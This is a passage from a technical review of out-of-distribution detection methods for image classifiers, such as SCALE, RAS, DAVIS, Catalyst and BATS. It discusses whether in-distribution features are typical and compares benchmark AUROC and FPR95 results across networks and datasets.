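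SCALE can still be of some use when a network has negative features. In the *DAVIS* experiments, SCALE had an FPR95 of 97.57% on Swin-B, a vision transformer, but 48.97% on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, which is slightly better than the 50.31% of plain energy.

### Repairing SCALE with absolute values

An earlier repair, used in LTS, sets negative features to zero before computing r. This gives r = 1 for both vectors in the example above, so r does not distinguish them. In *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim and colleagues instead compute r from absolute values. For (3, 1, −1, −2), the absolute values add up to 7 and the two largest to 5, so r is 7/5, or 1.4. For (3, 1, −2, −3), r is 9/6, or 1.5. SCALE still multiplies the original signed features.

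Their second change uses the final layer's weights. Multiplying each feature by its weight for the predicted class gives its contribution to that class's logit, which can be positive or negative. Anti-coherence, A, is the total size of the negative contributions divided by the total size of all contributions. If the weights for (3, 1, −1, −2) are (1, −0.5, −1, 0.5), the contributions are 3, −0.5, 1 and −1. The negative ones have a total size of 1.5 out of 5.5, so A is 0.27. Kim and colleagues found that A tends to be higher for OOD images, so they subtract a multiple of it from r. With a multiplier of 1, r falls from 1.4 to 1.13 and the scaling factor from 4.06 to 3.09.

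On five OpenOOD datasets with ImageNet as the ID data, the average AUROC was:

| Network | Energy | SCALE | Negative values set to zero in r | Absolute values in r | Absolute values and anti-coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 64.20% | 63.58% | 76.06% | 77.51% | 83.29% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.05% | 68.31% | 78.73% | 81.59% | 82.92% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 57.63% | 64.32% | 79.62% | 81.45% | 86.32% |
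| EfficientNet-B1 | 66.60% | 50.79% | 67.30% | 80.89% | 82.52% |

Most of the gain over SCALE comes from taking absolute values, which needs no extra setting. On ViT-B/16, anti-coherence improved AUROC but slightly worsened FPR95, from 61.10% to 63.18%. ResNet-50 has no negative features, so taking absolute values changes nothing, and anti-coherence raised AUROC only from 90.24% to 90.65%.

Across ten networks, the full method averaged an AUROC of 85.81% and an FPR95 of 52.76%, compared with 84.74% and 58.12% for Zhao and colleagues' shaping method, 84.27% and 61.46% for LAPS, and 82.05% and 65.67% for ReAct. Unlike those three, the new method needs no training data. BATS was not in the comparison because it requires batch normalization.

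With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the method had the best average AUROC, 91.62% compared with 89.64% for energy, but its FPR95 was no better than energy's. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than several simple detectors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some methods based on distances between features perform better.

### RAS: keeping only the order

Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) discards the feature values and keeps only their order. Guglielmo and Masana sort the features of each training image from largest to smallest and average the sorted lists. The resulting reference profile contains the average largest value, the average second-largest value and so on. RAS then replaces the largest feature in a new image with the first value in the profile, the second-largest with the second, and so on.

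After this step, every image has the same set of feature values, and images differ only in which channel has which value. This is the most extreme version of the typicality idea, since no image can have an unusual set of values. But RAS also removes any information in the values. For example, r becomes the same for every image, so the difference that SCALE uses on ResNet-50 disappears.

Guglielmo and Masana tested the methods on eight combinations of network and ID data. They tuned the other methods on separate OOD data, whereas RAS has nothing to tune. These are the average AUROC values:

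| ID data and network | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 89.31% | 82.90% | 85.18% | 90.24% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15% | 80.52% | 81.52% | 81.29% | 82.09% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51% | 88.13% | 90.51% | 90.29% | 89.51% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 87.15% | 89.68% | 90.42% | 86.55% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76% | 84.27% | 56.18% | 59.05% | 83.78% |
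| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 69.36% | 77.87% | 32.59% | 60.10% | 83.31% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 59.36% | 80.85% | 26.86% | 65.22% | 84.86% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 72.35% | 79.12% | 22.68% | 68.64% | 81.48% |

They report that RAS beat every other method in all but one of the eight setups. This is true for FPR95, but RAS had the highest AUROC in only five. On ResNet-50, the network on which most of these methods were developed, it was behind both ReAct and SCALE. On the SSB-hard images, it was also slightly behind plain energy, at 71.00% against 72.08%. Its main strength is that it never did worse on average than plain energy.

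*AdaSCALE* (2025), a refinement of SCALE, narrows this advantage. It adapts the scaling to each image according to an estimate of how likely the image is to be OOD. It bases this estimate on how much the features change when the input changes slightly, which requires an extra backward pass through the network. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, one of its two versions had a higher AUROC than RAS in seven of the eight setups, including 91.62% on ResNet-50, but RAS had the lowest FPR95 in six.

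RAS can also be applied before computing other scores. It usually helped, but on ImageNet with ResNet-50 it lowered the AUROC from 84.29% to 82.47% for ViM and from 81.55% to 80.82% for the maximum softmax probability. It worked well with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, adjusted for how features vary together. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAS reduced this detector's FPR95 from 69.5% to 41.0%, while adjusting only the length of the feature vector reduced it to 46.2%.

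RAS needs only a small sample of ID images to build its profile, and the images need not come from the training set. Processing takes 6% longer, and accuracy on ImageNet with ResNet-50 falls only from 76.17% to 76.04%. Using a separate profile for each predicted class did not improve detection on ImageNet, and applying RAS to many layers at once brought no consistent gain.

RAS did less well in a harder test that also counts altered pictures of known classes as ID. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, its AUROC was 70.25%, above energy (66.67%) but below ReAct (73.64%) and ASH (76.25%).

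### Are extreme high values the problem?

RAS both lowers values that are above the profile and raises values that are below it. Guglielmo and Masana tested the two changes separately and measured the average change in AUROC relative to plain energy, in percentage points:

| ID data | Only raising low values | Only lowering high values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.13 | +1.53 | +0.20 |
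| CIFAR-100 | +0.88 | +1.16 | +1.53 |
| ImageNet-200 | +1.86 | +1.01 | +2.45 |
| ImageNet | +2.17 | +2.01 | +2.86 |

On both ImageNet datasets, raising low values helped slightly more than lowering high ones, which suggests that extreme high values are not the only problem. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the benefit came from lowering high values, and doing both was much less effective.

Guglielmo and Masana also compared the sorted features of ID and OOD images. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the largest features of OOD images were higher than those of ID images on average, and the small ones were lower, which matches ReAct's explanation. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the pattern was reversed, with the largest OOD features lower than the ID ones. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 resembled CIFAR-10. These three setups all used ResNet-18, so they suspect that the pattern depends more on the network than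 on the data.

It is therefore reasonable to say that OOD images produce extremely high feature values on ResNet-50, but this is not true of networks in general. On these ResNet-18 networks, the average profile shows that OOD images don't typically have very large features, although a minority of them still could.

Lowering high values may have helped on CIFAR-10 because it made the energy scores less spread out, so the ID and OOD scores overlapped less even though their averages moved closer together. The gap between the averages fell from 3.13 to 2.60, or by 17%. The standard deviation of the ID scores fell from 1.51 to 1.05, or by 30%, and that of the OOD scores fell from 1.69 to 1.42.

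Full RAS had a similar effect on ImageNet. It reduced the gap by 9%, but reduced the standard deviations by more, 29% for ID scores and 25% for OOD scores. This gives some support to Zhu and colleagues' emphasis on variance, although variance matters here only relative to the gap. On CIFAR-10, full RAS reduced the gap by more than a third, which explains why it gained so little there.

### DAVIS: large values as evidence

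Unlike BATS, *DAVIS* increases feature values. Averaging each channel's grid can hide a strong local response. For example, a grid with the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 has the same average as one with four 1s. DAVIS either replaces the average with the grid's maximum or adds γ times the grid's standard deviation to the average. With γ = 0.5, adding the standard deviation gives 1.87 for the first grid and 1 for the second.

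Hassan and colleagues set γ using noisy ID images, then combined DAVIS with an existing detector. The average FPR95 was:

| Network and ID data | Detector | Without DAVIS | With standard deviation added | With maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SCALE | 24.76% | 22.80% | 25.12% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | SCALE | 36.09% | 30.27% | 29.66% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | SCALE | 98.68% | 46.99% | 55.64% |
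| Swin-B, ImageNet | KNN | 69.14% | 37.17% | 66.67% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | KNN | 67.21% | 39.43% | 80.67% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | DICE | 30.92% | 13.49% | 10.46% |

(DICE removes the final-layer weights that contribute least on training data.)

The results on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 fit the profiles that Guglielmo and Masana found. Using the maximum worked very well on ResNet-18, where high values are more common in ID images, but made detection slightly worse on ResNet-50, where they are more common in OOD images. On EfficientNet-B0, part of the gain may come simply from adding twice the standard deviation, which makes most negative features positive and would repair the ratio that SCALE depends on.

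DAVIS also helped with near-OOD images on Swin-B, where it lowered KNN's average FPR95 from 83.39% to 58.99%. On ResNet-50, its best version had an FPR95 of 75.82%, only about 2 points better than ASH-S.

### Catalyst: combining clipping and scaling

*Catalyst*, from the same group, multiplies the finished score by a factor and leaves the features unchanged. The factor is the sum over all channels of min(s, c), where s is the average, standard deviation or maximum of the channel's grid and c is a ceiling. The two example vectors, (0.4, 4.0, 0.6, 1.0) and (1.0, 2.0, 1.2, 1.8), both add up to 6.0, but with a ceiling of 1.5 their sums are 3.5 and 5.2. The factor is therefore larger for the second vector, whose features are more evenly spread.

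On the ImageNet test bed with ResNet-50, a factor based on the averages reduced average FPR95 from 57.48% to 28.42% for energy and from 30.77% to 17.02% for ReAct. The published improvement of 22.25% is the relative reduction from SCALE's 21.89%, the best earlier result in the table, to 17.02%.

Hassan and colleagues attribute the gains to information that averaging the grids destroys. But on ResNet-50, the version that uses only the averages was the best, ahead of those using the standard deviation (17.46%) and the maximum (17.64%), so the main benefit there must come from information that the ordinary features already contain. The lost information does seem to matter on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Combined with ReAct, the factor based on maxima gave an FPR95 of 13.19%, compared with 19.88% for the one based on averages.

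Catalyst's gains were much smaller with CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, where it was only marginally better than SCALE. Hassan and colleagues tested it only on convolutional networks. But in their ResNet-50 tests, clipping and scaling together did much better than either alone, so it isn't always necessary to choose between them.

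## Are in-distribution features in fact typical?

Most individual feature values of an ID input are typical, at least with the wider ranges that BATS uses, but whole feature vectors almost never are. Familiar objects seen under new conditions often look atypical too. BATS can still work because a detector only needs ID inputs to score higher than OOD inputs.

Zhu and colleagues state their assumption for one channel at a time: the classifier handles values between μ − λσ and μ + λσ better because they are more common in training. To say that ID features are typical can then mean any of these:

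- Most feature values of an ID input fall inside their channels' ranges.
- The feature vector as a whole is typical, so the values are also usual in combination.
- The means and standard deviations stored in training still describe the ID inputs that the system meets in use.

BATS does not need whole vectors to be typical, but the name "typical set" suggests that they are.

### How many values fall inside the range?

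Zhu and colleagues used six values of λ for BATS in their main experiments. The table shows how much of a normal distribution falls within the range for each value. The last column uses Chebyshev's inequality to give the smallest share that any distribution could have inside that range.

| λ | Network and training set | Inside the range | Above the range | Inside, for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
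| 0.4 | MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 31% | 34% | at least 0% |
| 0.7 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 52% | 24% | at least 0% |
| 1.0 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 68% | 16% | at least 0% |
| 1.25 | ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 79% | 11% | at least 36% |
| 1.5 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 87% | 7% | at least 56% |
| 3 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 0.1% | at least 89% |

For a normal distribution, values inside the range outnumber those outside only if λ is above 0.67. The λ used for MobileNet-V2 is lower, but any value inside the range is still more common than any value outside it, because the normal curve peaks at the mean.

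Since the lower end of the range often has no effect, the share of values above the range is a better guide to how much BATS changes. For ResNet-50 this share is 11%, close to the 10% that ReAct's best ceiling caps. For MobileNet-V2 it is 34%, and BATS greatly improved detection there. When Sun and colleagues capped a similar share of ResNet-50's features, 35%, detection became much worse than with plain energy. The share of ID values that a method clips evidently does not predict whether it will help.

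These shares assume an exact normal distribution, but many channels are skewed, and Zhu and colleagues do not count how many real values fall inside the range. If the clip acts on the average of each channel's grid, more ID values probably fall inside the range than the table shows, because this average varies less than the values at single positions, which μ and σ describe.

### Whole feature vectors

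With λ = 1.25 and normally distributed values, around 430 of ResNet-50's 2,048 features would be extreme for an average ID input, as calculated earlier. Correlation between features doesn't change this average, but it changes how often an input has no extreme features. If the features were independent, the probability of an input having none would be 0.789²⁰⁴⁸, or about 1 in 10²¹¹.

With λ = 3, about 0.4% of inputs would have all 2,048 feature values inside the range. The share would be 25% for the ResNet-18 for which Zhu and colleagues chose this setting, because it has only 512 features. For 99% of inputs to have all 2,048 values inside the range, λ would have to be about 4.6, and clipping would then have almost no effect.

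These figures are only an illustration, because real channels are correlated, though not perfectly. At the opposite extreme, where all channels rise and fall together, 79% of inputs would have every value inside the range at λ = 1.25, and the other 21% would have every value outside it.

### Shannon's typical set

Information theory has a precise definition of a typical whole. Suppose a source produces n independent symbols, x₁ to xₙ. The sequence is in Shannon's typical set if

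|−(1/n) log p(x₁, …, xₙ) − H| ≤ ε

Here H is the source's entropy, the average of −log p for one symbol, and ε is a small tolerance. When n is large, nearly every sequence the source produces is in this set.

The most probable sequence is usually not typical. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But there are about 2.4 × 10²³ sequences with 75 heads and only one with 100, so the actual sequence will very likely have around 75 heads.

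Feature vectors can behave the same way. If a vector has 2,048 independent values, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the vector of all zeros, but the squared length averages 2,048. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7, so nearly all such vectors have a length close to √2,048, or about 45.3, and lie in a thin shell around the mean.

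Clipping these values at ±1.25 reduces the usual length to 36.8, 12 standard deviations below the original average. Each value is now common for its channel, but ID images would practically never produce the vector as a whole.

This weakens the argument that the classifier handles clipped features well because they were common during training. Only the individual values were common, not their combination. The problem is less serious in the final layer, which only adds up weighted features, than it would be earlier in the network, because the layers that follow respond to combinations of channels.

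### Testing for typicality

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned Shannon's definition into an OOD detector for generative models, which learn how probable whole images are. They wanted to explain why one such model, Glow, gives house numbers from SVHN a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on, yet never generates anything that looks like a house number. They suggest that house numbers, like the sequence of 100 heads, have a high likelihood but are outside the typical set.

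Their test computes the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of images and compares it with the average over the training images. It rejects the batch if the difference is larger than it is for 99% of random batches of held-out ID images. A batch can therefore fail because its likelihood is too high or too low.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image SVHN batches, but only 1% of ID batches. It did much worse with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, rejecting only about 20% of 150-image batches. With Glow trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than the average likelihood of held-out faces was.

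Nalisnick and colleagues also tested directly whether batches of images lie near the shell. Glow converts each image into a vector, and the vectors of ID images should follow a standard normal distribution and so lie near the shell. When the model was trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only 35% of SVHN batches of 25 images. When the model was trained on pictures of clothing, the test rejected nearly all batches of letters but no batches of handwritten digits.

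More recently, *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) measured typicality on single images, which are what a classifier's OOD detector has to judge. It used continuous normalizing flows, a newer kind of generative model that maps images to noise and back. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the typicality test had an AUROC of 79.0% on SVHN, compared with 10.5% for plain likelihood, but its AUROC on CelebA was 42.1%, which is worse than chance. The typicality test did worse than plain likelihood in four of the six combinations of datasets.

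In the SVHN comparison, the test gave its highest OOD scores to CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds. These images are in-distribution, but their likelihoods are unusually high.

Bomatter and colleagues propose a stricter test, SITN, which checks whether an image's noise values look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, based on both the shape of their distribution and the correlations between them. SITN had an AUROC of 94.6% on SVHN and 67.1% on CelebA, so typicality is more useful when the test examines more than the likelihood. But some ID images are atypical even in a space built to make ID data typical. Some CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds fail the test because the flow does not turn large uniform patches into ordinary noise.

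These tests use typicality in nearly the opposite way to BATS. They treat an atypical input as suspicious, while BATS pulls extreme values back into the typical range, which removes some of the evidence that the input was atypical.

### Is typicality the right explanation?

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) argues that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary between ID and OOD data. In the coin example, one could remove a single sequence with 75 heads from the set and add the sequence with 100 heads. The new set would be the same size and slightly more probable, so it would be just as justified as a boundary. Unlike the new set, the typical set contains only sequences that are about equally probable, but OOD detection doesn't require this.

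They think it more likely that the generative models are wrong. A house number should never occur in a collection of animals and vehicles, so its true probability is zero, but a small error in the model can give it a high probability. Suppose the ID data consist of a million equally likely images, and a model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 OOD images. Each OOD image then has a higher likelihood (1.00 × 10⁻⁶) than each ID image (0.99 × 10⁻⁶), although the model still generates an ID image 99% of the time.

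Preliminary experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues support this view. Their test uses the model's entropy, which they could estimate from generated images or from the training images. For a perfect model, the two estimates would agree given enough images. The estimate from the training images gave markedly better detection, which suggests that the model's distribution differed from that of the data.

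The shell argument is also difficult to extend to real features, whose channels are not independent. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that it is hard to generalize the typical set beyond simple cases, such as independent components, while keeping the property that nearly all samples fall close to it.

### Density in a classifier's features

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how probable whole feature vectors are in a real classifier. They trained a diffusion model on the penultimate features of ResNet-18 and used the likelihood of a new image's features as its score. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution with a separate variance for each channel and no correlations. This is close to the picture of ID features behind BATS. The AUROC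 values for near-OOD and far-OOD data were:

| ID data | Normal distribution | Diffusion model | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.2%, 75.4% | 87.3%, 91.7% | 90.6%, 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5%, 67.2% | 76.2%, 79.4% | 80.2%, 82.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 70.9%, 77.2% | 52.2%, 63.8% | 81.6%, 93.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model did far better than the normal distribution. Much of what distinguishes an ID vector there must lie in the exact shape of the channels' distributions or in how the channels vary together, which a mean and standard deviation for each channel don't capture. On ImageNet-200, the diffusion model was close to chance on near-OOD data. Järve and colleagues suspect it was too small to learn the features of 200 classes.

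With CIFAR-100, they also found that the likelihoods of held-out test images differed from those of the training images, possibly because of overfitting. If overfitting in the classifier contributed, training statistics like those BATS uses may describe even ordinary new images imperfectly.

Järve and colleagues also show that density depends on the scale of measurement, so stretching one part of a scale can turn the point of highest density into one of low density. The ranges in BATS have a similar weakness, because μ ± λσ would cover a different set of images if the network stored the logarithm of each feature. Percentiles would avoid this because they depend only on the order of the values.

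### A channel that recognizes one class

A range can contain nearly all ID values and still exclude the ones that matter. Suppose a feature has the value v for every image of one class and zero for all other images. With 1,000 equally common classes, its mean is 0.001v and its standard deviation is 0.0316v. With λ = 1.25, the upper end of the range is

0.001v + 1.25 × 0.0316v = 0.04v

The range contains 99.9% of the channel's ID values, but clipping removes 96% of the signal that identifies the class. λ would have to be at least 31.6 to leave the signal intact.

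The loss is smaller with fewer classes. With ten, as in CIFAR-10, the mean is 0.1v and the standard deviation is 0.3v. At λ = 3, the upper end is exactly v, so BATS would not change the signal. At λ = 0.7, the setting for the WideResNet, the upper end would be 0.31v. That network also had the largest loss on Tiny ImageNet.

ReAct reduces a specialized channel's signal much less than BATS does. If v is 2, ReAct's ceiling of 1.00 halves the signal, while BATS with λ = 1.25 reduces it to 0.08. A channel that is rarely active has a small standard deviation, so BATS gives it a narrow range, however important the channel is for its class.

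BATS did better than ReAct on ResNet-50, so probably few important channels in that network are as specialized as this one. A channel that is active for 100 of the 1,000 classes would keep almost half of its signal. An OOD image that activates a specialized channel loses the same share of the signal as an ID image, so the cut does harm only if ID images depend on such channels more than OOD images do.

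### Rare ID inputs

Zhu and colleagues say that BATS is robust to rare ID examples because it reduces the variance of the features. This makes sense if an extreme value has lowered an ID input's score. Suppose a feature of 4.0 has a weight of −1 for the correct class. It lowers that class's logit by 4.0, but by only about 1.6 after clipping to 1.625, so the score may rise. If the weight is positive, clipping lowers the logit instead, as it did for the zebra. This is probably more common among high-scoring inputs, since their top logit is often large because of a large feature with a positive weight.

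Their results are averages over all ID images, so they do not settle the question. A threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images rejects 2,500. FPR95 would be the same whether those 2,500 were spread across all 1,000 classes or were every image of 50 classes. A direct test would compare rejection rates for common and rare kinds of ID image, with and without clipping.

*Beyond Confidence* (2023) found that classifiers are less accurate and more overconfident on atypical inputs and rare classes. Rarity can also mislead a detector based on likelihood. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns how often each breed occurs. The model may treat any dog as 100 times more OOD-like than any cat, simply because each dog breed is rarer. The paper proposes modeling only the coarse features that distinguish ID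 from OOD data.

Unequal class sizes would affect BATS too, because it would remove more of the signal from rarer classes. If the class in the one-class example made up one training image in 10,000, instead of one in 1,000, the upper end of the range would fall from 0.04v to 0.013v. Experiments on ImageNet hardly test this, because its classes are of similar size.

### Familiar classes under new conditions

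A change in lighting, style or image quality can alter the features of a familiar object. Researchers call this covariate shift, and they disagree about whether a detector should accept such images. *COOkeD* (2025) treats them as ID because the classifier should be able to label them. Mondal and colleagues argue that a detector should flag them because they can make the network unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also includes covariate shift among the shifts to detect, and uses several altered versions of ImageNet as OOD data.

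If such images count as ID, the training statistics no longer describe all ID data. Suppose a new camera raises a channel's mean by half a standard deviation. With λ = 1.25, the share of values that BATS clips for being above the range rises from 11% to 23%.

How atypical a familiar image becomes when corrupted depends on the kind of corruption. Bomatter and colleagues applied 19 kinds to CIFAR-10 images and measured how well the likelihood-based typicality test distinguished the corrupted images from the originals. The AUROC was at least 99% for all four kinds of random noise, but only 48% for fog and 44% for JPEG compression, which is no better than chance.

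Guglielmo and Masana also ran RAS and other methods on full-spectrum OOD detection, a harder test that counts altered images of known classes as ID. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, including these images lowered energy's AUROC by 17 points and ReAct's by 14. ReAct's advantage over energy therefore grew, so its clipping did not make the problem worse.

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect in models that match images with text. When the ID images included altered ones, ID scores varied more, and some moved closer to the OOD scores.

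### Does BATS need typical inputs?

The best defense of BATS is that it can work even if ID inputs are not typical, because detection depends on ranking ID inputs above OOD inputs. Clipping can distort the features of every ID input and still help if it lowers OOD scores more than ID scores.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath give an example in which a model's errors improve OOD detection. They treated a trained Glow model as the true source of the ID data and trained a second, less accurate model on 40,000 samples from it. With CelebA as the OOD data, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.96 under the true model and 0.98 under the second. The second model's errors lowered the likelihood of the CelebA images more than that of the ID images.

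Altering features also appears to do little harm to classification. Mild clipping hardly changed ResNet-50's accuracy, and Guglielmo and Masana found that feature-altering methods left average accuracy stable on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Zhu and colleagues found that BATS reduced ResNet-50's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 3.56% to 2.12%.

However, Zhu and colleagues themselves warn that clipping may discard information that matters in real-world use.

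BATS can help even when its range excludes most ID values, and it can hurt even when the range includes nearly all of them. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the range would include 99.7% of values if they were normally distributed, but BATS still made detection worse on Tiny ImageNet.

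## When do unfamiliar inputs produce typical features?

An OOD input can produce typical features because its class closely resembles a known one, because the network has no feature that responds to what is new about it, or because clipping has removed the extreme value that distinguished it from in-distribution inputs. Choosing a better typical range can help only in the last case.

### Features shared with a known class

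A picture of a wolf activates nearly all the features that a picture of a dog does. If the network was trained on dogs but not wolves, it will probably label the wolf a dog and give it a high score. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this the "familiarity trap". The Tiny ImageNet images on which BATS made detection worse may be a milder case, since few of their features seem extreme.

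Unfamiliar inputs may produce typical features more often as a classifier learns more classes. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) suggests that when there are many known classes, a new class is more likely to share features with at least one of them.

### Features that the network never learned

Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart, so a network that separates cars from trucks needs no feature for fur. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues trained a small network on the cars and trucks of CIFAR-10 and tested it on dogs. It labeled the dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

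A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of test images correctly, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7% on the dogs. Classifying the training images did not require features that distinguish cats from dogs, although the two are easy to tell apart.

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) compares such networks to kittens in a 1970 experiment. The kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines, and were later almost blind to lines in the other direction.

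### Extreme values that clipping removes

In the earlier three-channel example, BATS clips every feature to the range from 0.375 to 1.625. Suppose a familiar image has the features 1.5, 1.2 and 1.6, and an unfamiliar one has 1.5, 1.2 and 4.0. Clipping reduces the 4.0 to 1.625, so the two images then have almost identical features.

With the weights from that example, clipping lowers the unfamiliar image's energy score from 6.69 to 4.47 and leaves the familiar image's score at 4.46. This is an improvement because the unfamiliar image no longer scores much higher than the familiar one. But clipping also discards information that a distance-based detector could have used to separate the original features easily.

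Clipping does more harm if the third channel has a negative weight. With a weight of −0.5 for both classes, the largest logit is 3.40 for the familiar image and 2.20 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar image correctly scores higher. Clipping raises the unfamiliar image's logit to 3.39, which almost removes the difference. BATS's large average gains suggest that such cases are in the minority on the standard benchmarks, but do not show how common they are.

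### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that failures like these are inherent in the usual approach. Feature distances measure whether an input's features are atypical, and logits measure whether the classifier is unsure of the label. Neither property is the same as coming from another distribution.

To test features, they trained a linear classifier to separate the penultimate features of ImageNet images from those of one OOD dataset. They call this classifier an oracle because, unlike a real detector, it is trained on examples of the OOD data. They then measured its AUROC on new images from the same two sources and called the remaining error irreducible. One of their OOD datasets, ImageNet-OOD, contains images from ImageNet-21K whose classes do not overlap in meaning with ImageNet's 1,000. Even with ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale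 data, more than 5% of the error on this dataset was irreducible.

The Mahalanobis distance also causes errors by including directions of the feature space that are irrelevant to the OOD data at hand. Li and colleagues kept only the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, choosing the number of directions that worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so a user would need to know the OOD data in advance to choose the directions.

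Logits have different problems. Many ImageNet images show several objects and could reasonably be given more than one label, so the classifier is often unsure. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores separated these ID images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Classifiers are also often confident about OOD images. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. The largest logit, the energy score and the entropy of the class probabilities all averaged above 60%.

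The results were worse for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its FPR95 was at least 95% on sentence pairs based on image captions. On pairs based on Wikipedia questions, it was 83% to 88% in the paper's table but above 92% in the paper's text.

### Are the errors irreducible?

The oracle's errors are irreducible only for a linear score computed from the penultimate layer. A nonlinear score could do better, as in the example where a feature equals 2 on every ID image and 0 or 6 on OOD images. Earlier layers may also contain information that the penultimate layer has lost.

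Garrepalli had already used a nonlinear oracle, a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. The networks were ResNet-34s that knew six of CIFAR-10's ten classes or 80 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, and the remaining classes served as OOD data. Some of the networks also learned to reconstruct the image from its features. The AUROC values were:

| ID data and training task | Best ordinary score | Oracle | Oracle, with a network also trained on the new classes |
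|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classification | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, classification and reconstruction | 78.7% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-100, classification | 71.7% | 80.3% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100, classification and reconstruction | 72.4% | 82.8% | 85.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the features contained much more information about novelty than the ordinary scores extracted. Adding the reconstruction task raised the oracle's AUROC from 90.5% to 98.3%, so some of the missing information had been lost only because it was unnecessary for classification. The ordinary score barely improved, though, so better features help little without a score that can use them.

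The CIFAR-100 results look more like a real limit, but these networks classified only 56% to 58% of images correctly. Better classifiers might well have had more informative features.

Both oracles learned from examples of the same new classes they were tested on. Their results show that the information exists, but not that a detector could find it without such examples. Li and colleagues argue convincingly that which features matter depends on OOD data the user doesn't have.

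Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that logit-based scores do no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that these images often show zebras. The average FPR95 of 66.5% covers only a simple score without clipping. On iNaturalist with ResNet-50, all four scores they tested had an FPR95 between 68% and 72%, but a ResNet-50 with BATS had an FPR95 of 12.57% on Zhu and colleagues' iNaturalist plants. The images and the network's training may differ, but the higher error rate is clearly not a fixed property of ResNet-50.

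### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis explains how detectors could work well even if they measure the wrong thing. It holds that a detector based on the largest logit works mainly because new objects lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in them. For example, a network that classifies dogs and trains gives a bus a low score if the bus activates few of the features that count toward either class.

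In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes had about 10 active features (those above 1) on average, while images of the other four classes had about 6.

One experiment tested whether the missing features describe the object rather than the background. A network was trained on eight kinds of object, with seven others held out, and then only the object in each picture was blurred. If blurring the object lowers a feature's activation, the feature responds to something present in the object. If blurring raises the activation, the feature responds to the absence of something.

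They then took the new image with the lowest top logit and compared each feature's contribution to that logit with its average contribution in known images of the predicted class. Features that respond to something present and have positive weights lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that respond to an absence and have negative weights lowered it by 1.1, and the rest by less than 0.2 in total.

Across all 857 new images, the features in the largest group accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. In the images that were hardest to detect, these features contributed more than they did in an average known image, so the new objects' features resembled those of especially good examples of a known class.

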